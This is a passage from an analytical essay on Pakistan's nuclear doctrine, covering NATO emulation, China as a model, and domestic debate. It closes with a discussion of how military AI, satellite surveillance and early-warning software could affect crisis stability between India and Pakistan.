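Tasleem and Dalton's position is slightly awkward. They criticize Pakistan for adopting NATO's strategy without the means to carry it out, but they also say that copying it perfectly would be beyond Pakistan's means and would bring all the risks NATO never resolved. These criticisms are consistent only if Pakistan should rely less on tactical nuclear weapons, which Tasleem and Dalton come close to saying in the article.

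### Borrowed ideas or Indian forces?

The article also argues that emulation has driven Pakistan's nuclear build-up until deterrence has become "a solution in search of a problem", and that emulation will probably lead Pakistan to acquire and deploy ever more weapons.

The evidence is not enough to support this claim. Shared books and phrases show where Pakistani strategists found their language, but not what Pakistan would have built if its strategists had read other books. A survey of citations cannot rule out Akhtar's rival explanation, that Pakistan was responding to its security environment.

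Some of the article's examples support Akhtar. In 2002 the scholar and later politician Shireen Mazari wrote that Pakistan was too narrow to "afford the luxury" of battlefield nuclear weapons. By 2014 she supported them, citing India's missile defence programme and Cold Start. Her view of the Indian threat had changed in those 12 years, although the Western classics had not. Tasleem and Dalton observe that most Pakistani scholarship drew on Western arguments for tactical weapons after the first test of the Nasr missile in 2011. These writers may only have been justifying a decision that the military had already made.

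India is a useful comparison, though the article does not make it. If Hooey is right that India also followed the established nuclear powers, the two neighbours borrowed much the same ideas but adopted opposite policies on first use. Something besides those ideas must have mattered, and the difference in conventional strength is a good candidate.

Borrowed ideas could still have influenced how Pakistanis saw the threat. A 1997 American article that Pakistani authors still cite frequently warned that India might destroy most of Pakistan's missiles in a first strike and use missile defences to stop the rest. More than 20 years later, India's missile defence programme was still at an early stage. Tasleem and Dalton conclude that Pakistan was reacting more to India's aspirations than to anything India had deployed. This is their best evidence that ideas mattered, but a cautious planner who had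 never read an American strategist might also have prepared early, since missiles take years to develop.

A 2019 review in South Asian Voices accepts that Pakistan's doctrine emulates NATO's but finds the argument about the arms build-up "not fully developed". The reviewer points out that NATO kept improving its weapon designs, while Pakistan has to rely on designs tested only once, so copying the strategy does not give Pakistan NATO's confidence that the weapons will work. The reviewer also raises a domestic explanation, that full-spectrum deterrence may help the military keep its dominant position in national security policy, but leaves it for further research.

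The forecast of ever greater numbers looks weaker now that, by the estimate of Kristensen and colleagues, the stockpile has not grown since 2023.

### China as another model

China was another, much closer example for Pakistan. The two countries have long cooperated on nuclear technology, and both were short of money and technology in the early years of their programmes. Yet Tasleem and Dalton found hardly any familiarity with Chinese ideas about deterrence in Pakistani writing.

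In Karachi, Tasleem praised China's Cold War approach, saying that China had understood deterrence as mainly psychological even while it faced threats from both the Soviet Union and the United States. If an attacker expects to lose even a few cities, having many times more warheads may not matter much.

The review in South Asian Voices draws on China's example to recommend that Pakistan build a secure second-strike capability, offer a conditional promise of no first use, and stock more conventional missiles so that it can respond to an attack without nuclear weapons. The promise would be the hardest for Pakistan to accept, since its nuclear weapons exist largely to deter a conventional invasion, which China had the territory and population to absorb. A secure second-strike capability might require more weapons, perhaps at sea, and Pakistan's planners already cite it as a reason to expand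 the arsenal.

China has meanwhile moved away from its old model. Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, reports that China has nearly 500 warheads and the world's fastest-growing arsenal, and that it is building silos and deploying missiles with several warheads each. China officially keeps the main features of its old strategy, but it now bases conventional and nuclear missiles together, so an American attack on one kind might hit the other and set off a nuclear war. Pakistan would be unwise to copy this, given Tasleem's worry that India might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one.

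China's past still shows that a country with powerful enemies can live for decades with a small arsenal. It is less clear whether China kept its arsenal small for strategic reasons or because it lacked the means to build more. According to Sethi, some experts think China is expanding its arsenal because American missile defences and precise conventional weapons threaten its ability to retaliate. Pakistani officials make a very similar argument about India. Today's China is therefore at least as useful an example for defenders of Pakistan's policy as it is for Tasleem.

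### Why so few people object

In the Carnegie Endowment paper (2016), Ahmed describes Pakistan's debate on tactical weapons as one between academics and serving and retired military officials. Tasleem's Copeland fellowship project aimed to bring in more people who would argue for new ideas. A biographical note from the time gives its title as "Challenging the Status Quo: Creating a Constituency for Vertical Nonproliferation in Pakistan". Vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of an existing arsenal, as opposed to the spread of weapons to new countries. Her later South Asian Voices profile calls the project "Creating a Constituency for Unilateral Nuclear Arms Control in Pakistan". The word "unilateral" is striking because Pakistan's usual arms control proposals depend on India's agreement.

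She explained part of the difficulty in a 2022 essay for South Asian Voices about Imran Khan, who had just lost power as prime minister in a no-confidence vote. Khan was drawing huge crowds by attacking the new government and the military's role in politics, but he repeated the military's own themes on nuclear weapons. He told a rally that dropping an atomic bomb would be better than letting "thieves" run the country, and warned in an interview that bankruptcy would force Pakistan to give up its nuclear weapons.

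Tasleem objected that the remark about a bomb trivialised mass death. It also implied that the military, the only group in Pakistan able to use nuclear weapons, might use them at home. Khan's question about whose hands were safe ignored her more basic point that nuclear weapons are not safe in anyone's hands. His talk of forced disarmament supported the old story of a country under siege that needs a strong protector. Since the 1990s, she argued, the military had encouraged suspicion that elected politicians might give up the bomb under Western pressure. Parties that questioned the military's view of national security suffered badly for it, so most stopped.

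Tasleem saw one hopeful sign in the reaction to the government's 2022–23 budget. Pakistanis on Twitter mocked the spending on defence, including nuclear weapons and missiles, while the country waited for a bailout from the International Monetary Fund. She called this "a rare rupture" in the supposed consensus on the bomb. The evidence is weak, since Twitter users are a small and unrepresentative group, and anger over a budget may fade without turning into opposition to nuclear weapons. Tasleem wanted politicians to take up the questions behind the mockery, starting with whether Pakistan needs nuclear weapons at all.

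The bomb became less prominent in public life, but its critics contributed little to the change. In May 2026, Tasleem noticed that Islamabad was full of posters celebrating the previous year's fighting with India, but none of them showed nuclear-capable missiles. The anniversary of the 1998 nuclear tests also passed quietly. She infers from the displays that the state left the missiles out deliberately, because a conventional military success does more than the bomb to make the armed forces popular.

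Change could also come from within the army. Smith found that many recent students at the staff college considered militants a greater military threat than India, and he thought such officers might be more open to peace. Tasleem was doubtful, because the army presents militancy largely as an extension of the Indian threat. She agreed with Smith that young officers' careers depend on loyalty to the army's views, which discourages criticism. But she did not rule out change in a generation that had grown up with social media.

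According to APLN, Tasleem's doctoral research investigates the diplomatic practices and the "discursive, material, and social structures" behind the hegemony of nuclear deterrence in Pakistan. Hegemony here means that the idea of deterrence is so dominant that people take it for common sense. The research is broader than the 2019 article, which left open why Pakistani strategists still preferred books from the 1950s and 1960s.

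In 2024 Tasleem and Ramana argued that opponents of the bomb were partly responsible for their own lack of influence. For 25 years most had concentrated on accidents, theft, weak command and control, arms races, and the limits of short-range missiles. Arguments about these risks can unintentionally make nuclear weapons seem normal. A critic who complains that a missile is hard to control invites the reply that the army will control it better. Warnings about the horror of nuclear war also have little effect on people who believe the weapons prevent all large wars. Tasleem and Ramana would rather show how nuclear weapons affect everyday social and political life.

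The criticism applies to much of Tasleem's own work. Her 2016 paper focused on command and control and the practical limits of Nasr, and her 2026 article again stressed the danger of misread missile launches. Officials who would never consider disarmament may still listen to arguments about risk, and Pakistan could act on some of them now.

Ullah, a researcher at the Balochistan Think Tank Network in Quetta, published a hostile reply to the 2024 article. He complains that it calls for eliminating all nuclear weapons without explaining who would bring this about, and that it gives no example of two nuclear-armed rivals disarming. These are fair objections to anyone who wants Pakistan to disarm, but less so to Tasleem's earlier proposals for restraint.

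Ullah also argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons have been worth the money if they prevent destruction on the scale of Ukraine's. He cites a World Bank estimate that rebuilding Ukraine would cost about $486 billion, more than Pakistan's annual output of around $345 billion. This assumes that Pakistan would otherwise have suffered a war like Ukraine's, which deterrence sceptics dispute. Even if he is right, the comparison justifies having some nuclear weapons but doesn't show how many Pakistan needs.

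## New technology, AI and strategic stability

Tasleem does not appear to have published anything on artificial intelligence (AI), so the arguments about AI and nuclear risk in South Asia come from other writers. She has made a few brief remarks about technology in general, mainly in her 2015 talk in Karachi and her 2019 article with Dalton.

In Karachi, Tasleem described technology as one of the causes of the nuclear competition between India and Pakistan. Dawn reported her as saying that Pakistan feels psychological pressure to expand its programme and so brings in more sophisticated weapons, until technology "becomes a driver behind competition". She also mentioned that scientists have a stake in the work. A laboratory that has finished one missile needs another project to keep its staff and budget, and the government will probably ask the same laboratory whether a better missile is possible.

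She gave the example of India developing missile defences while Pakistan spent more on cruise missiles. A simpler explanation fits just as well, which is that the defences themselves gave Pakistan a military reason to spend more on those missiles. A weapon that Pakistan built without any new Indian threat to answer would be better evidence, but Dawn's report of the talk doesn't mention one.

She also warned that the nuclear programme was vulnerable to cyber attack. This danger probably grows as Pakistan moves weapons into the field. An intruder in a computer network can do little with a warhead stored in pieces, since people still have to assemble it. But a missile battery near the border depends on messages from headquarters. An attacker could block those messages, delaying an order to fire or to stop, or do more harm by forging them.

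In 2019 Tasleem and Dalton wrote that new technologies such as cyber capabilities would probably compound the risks of copying NATO. Under flexible response, for example, a government may use a few nuclear weapons and then wait to see whether the enemy stops. Its leaders have to know what they have hit, keep control of their own troops and talk to the enemy during the war. Pakistan would have to do this against an opponent that might be able to disrupt its communications.

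### AI outside the launch system

The debate over AI and nuclear weapons in South Asia is several years old. Half of SIPRI (2020), a volume on AI and nuclear risk from the Stockholm peace research institute, covers strategic stability in the region. One chapter's subtitle, "New horses for an old wagon?", still describes the problem fairly. AI might change the rivalry between India and Pakistan, or it might only speed up the existing dangers.

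Sahar Khan takes something like the second view in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026). Khan is an independent analyst and former deputy director of the South Asia programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Khan writes that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in either country, but that both are rapidly adding it to their conventional forces, which could still affect nuclear decisions. It could speed up weapons, shorten the time leaders have to decide, make attacks easier to deny, and change each side's view of who has the advantage.

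In a hypothetical crisis, Indian software picks out targets at several Pakistani air bases from satellite images in minutes, a job that would have taken a team of analysts a day. India strikes the bases with conventional missiles. Pakistan's commanders see that they are quickly losing aircraft, some of which may have a nuclear role. They can't tell whether India is punishing Pakistan for a terrorist attack or has begun to destroy its nuclear forces. Pakistan's leaders now have a nuclear decision to make and less time to make it, even though no computer has been involved in ordering a nuclear launch.

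The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and adds that India "launched such an attack" in the 2025 war. The fighting in May 2025 makes this scenario plausible, but it is poor evidence that AI was responsible, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. The repair contracts that Kristensen and colleagues examined support only part of the claim about India, because they can't show how India chose its targets or whether it meant to threaten Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

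Khan's argument also fits the shift towards conventional arms that Tasleem described in 2026. She noticed senior leaders of Pakistan's new rocket force appearing at international defence meetings such as the Shangri-La Dialogue, and interpreted this as a signal of conventional readiness. If the two countries would now fight mainly with conventional missiles, AI that makes those missiles faster and more accurate also affects nuclear risk, given her worry that launches could be misread.

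### Would better surveillance calm a crisis?

AI could plausibly make both India and Pakistan safer. Software that compares thousands of satellite images could detect Indian tanks leaving their depots for a Cold Start attack early enough for Pakistan to move troops, giving it less need to rely on nuclear threats. It could also show that the tanks haven't moved, which might be even more useful when rumours are spreading. Better analysis of commercial satellite images might also let Pakistan check some alarming reports without the foreign help that Tasleem suggested.

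In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi agrees that AI can improve data processing and intelligence, but she worries that its speed and errors also create new routes to unintended nuclear escalation.

A seminar paper presented at the Belfer Center goes further and argues that better awareness can itself deepen suspicion. As AI shows each side more of what the other is doing, promises of restraint become harder to believe, and eventually each side interprets the other's restraint as preparation. For example, an Indian commander might keep his missiles in their garrisons as a gesture of calm, but Pakistani analysts who can now see every fuel delivery and maintenance crew there may conclude that he is getting ready. According to the paper, India and Pakistan are especially prone to this because they are close together, have little time to decide and keep having crises.

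The paper offers a conceptual framework, so its claim is about what could happen. The effect probably depends on what each side is watching. Pakistan has good reason to feel calmer if it can see that Indian tanks are still in their depots. India might also feel calmer if it could follow Pakistan's mobile missile launchers, but Pakistan would not, because India could attack any launcher it could follow. The same satellites and software can track both tanks and launchers, and neither government can prove that it is using them only to track tanks.

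### Finding hidden missiles

The fear of losing those launchers is the more serious argument against military AI. Tasleem opened her 2016 paper on nuclear doctrine with Kidwai's remark that the arsenals of India and Pakistan had made war "near redundant" as an instrument of policy. He credited "the tried-and-tested concept of MAD", or mutually assured destruction, which depends on both sides having a second-strike capability. *Emerging Technologies and the Threat to South Asian Security*, an article in a Pakistani strategic studies journal, describes concerns that AI could undermine that capability by making hidden and mobile nuclear forces easier to target.

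Simple arithmetic shows why the fear is often exaggerated and why it won't go away. Suppose Pakistan has 50 mobile launchers, and India has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, India has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying all 50 (0.9 to the power of 50), and on average five launchers survive. No sane Indian leader would attack at those odds. But if the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all of them jumps to about 60 per cent. A small improvement therefore matters far more when the chance of destroying each launcher is already high than a large improvement does when it is low.

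Real launchers would not be independent in this way. A new method of spotting them might expose many at once, while good tunnels or decoys might defeat it altogether. Pakistan could also use AI to make its launchers' movements less predictable. India would have to find nearly every weapon at the same moment and track each one until a missile arrived, which is much harder than finding most of them at some point during a week. *Emerging Technologies* presents the danger as a concern about what AI might make possible, but does not show that India can do it.

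But Pakistan's leaders might act on the fear before India had any such ability. They could build more launchers, send them out of their bases early in a crisis or, at worst, use the weapons before losing them. Fears about AI could have the same effect as India's unfinished missile defences had in Tasleem and Dalton's account. These fears would be hard to correct, since India is unlikely to reveal how well it can track Pakistani missiles, and Pakistan might not believe India if it did.

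Mirza and Mujahid (2025), in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, expect the two countries to enter an AI arms race that raises the risk of inadvertent escalation. They argue that India leads the race and is forcing Pakistan to follow. Defenders of Pakistan's nuclear policy explain the growth of its arsenal in much the same way. Both explanations have the same weakness, because a Pakistani programme that responds to India's announcements instead of its working systems could grow quickly without making Pakistan safer. Tasleem's 2015 point about technology may apply even better to AI than to missiles, because AI has many civilian uses and companies will develop it whatever the two armies want. For the same reason, the interests of nuclear scientists probably explain less of AI's development.

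Experts from both countries are willing to discuss the subject. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia*, by Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, draws on a survey and two dialogues with members of the Indian and Pakistani nuclear policy communities in 2024 and 2025. The dialogues were unofficial or semi-official, so participants could explore ideas without committing their governments. According to APLN's summary of Khan's commentary, India and Pakistan do not need broad arms control agreements to lower the risks from AI. A modest arrangement, such as a reliable channel for questions about a suspicious launch, would be far easier to agree on than limits on software, which neither side could easily inspect. Tasleem's proposal for a legal commitment to keep communication channels open would serve the same purpose.

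### Early warning and the authority to fire

Two of the problems that Tasleem raised about Pakistan's nuclear policy also bear on AI, although she has not drawn the connection. One is that first use requires early warning, and she and Dalton found no public sign of it in Pakistan. AI might look like an inexpensive way to fill the gap. In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, Patil notes that several states are considering AI to make their early-warning systems more efficient, at the risk of more false warnings of attack.

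Software can only interpret what radars and satellites detect, however, so it can't make up for missing ones. There is also no record of a real nuclear missile attack to train it on, so its designers would have to use simulations and tests. The misread launches that worry Tasleem are an even harder problem. If the same type of missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, its path on a radar screen may look the same in both cases, and better software can't recover information that the radar never collected.

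Errors would also add up. A warning system that checked its data once a minute and wrongly reported an attack once in every 100,000 checks would raise about five false alarms a year. Officers would soon learn to doubt it in peacetime, but they might not in a crisis, when the system would probably make more mistakes because the sky would be full of drones and conventional missiles. A ballistic missile can travel between India and Pakistan in well under ten minutes, which leaves little time to find the error. The Arms Control Association also warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

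AI would be more useful, and less dangerous, for warning of a ground invasion. Tanks take hours or days to assemble, so people could check an AI warning against other evidence before acting on it. If Pakistan uses AI for early warning, ground invasion seems the better place to start, especially if the warning leads Pakistan to move conventional forces first.

The other problem is who has the authority to fire. Sethi observes broad agreement on keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes the final decision, even as militaries build machine learning into nuclear command systems. The Friday Times, a Pakistani weekly, has published an article on whether states should ever let machines run their nuclear deterrent entirely. However, a commitment to keep a human in the loop does not specify which human. An officer with a Nasr battery would satisfy it as well as the National Command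 Authority would, so it does not address the pressure to delegate that worried Tasleem in 2016.

AI could relieve some of that pressure. If headquarters had a clearer and faster picture of the battle, it would have less reason to hand over authority in advance. But if Pakistan came to fear a sudden attack on its leaders or their communications, it might give officers that authority so that the weapons could still be fired. Keeping the decision in Islamabad wouldn't guarantee a careful one. The Arms Control Association warns that software may give commanders a menu of responses that leaves out more creative ones. If the menu listed two nuclear strikes but not the option of waiting an hour and telephoning Delhi, a person would still give the order, but the software's omission would have settled an important part of the decision.
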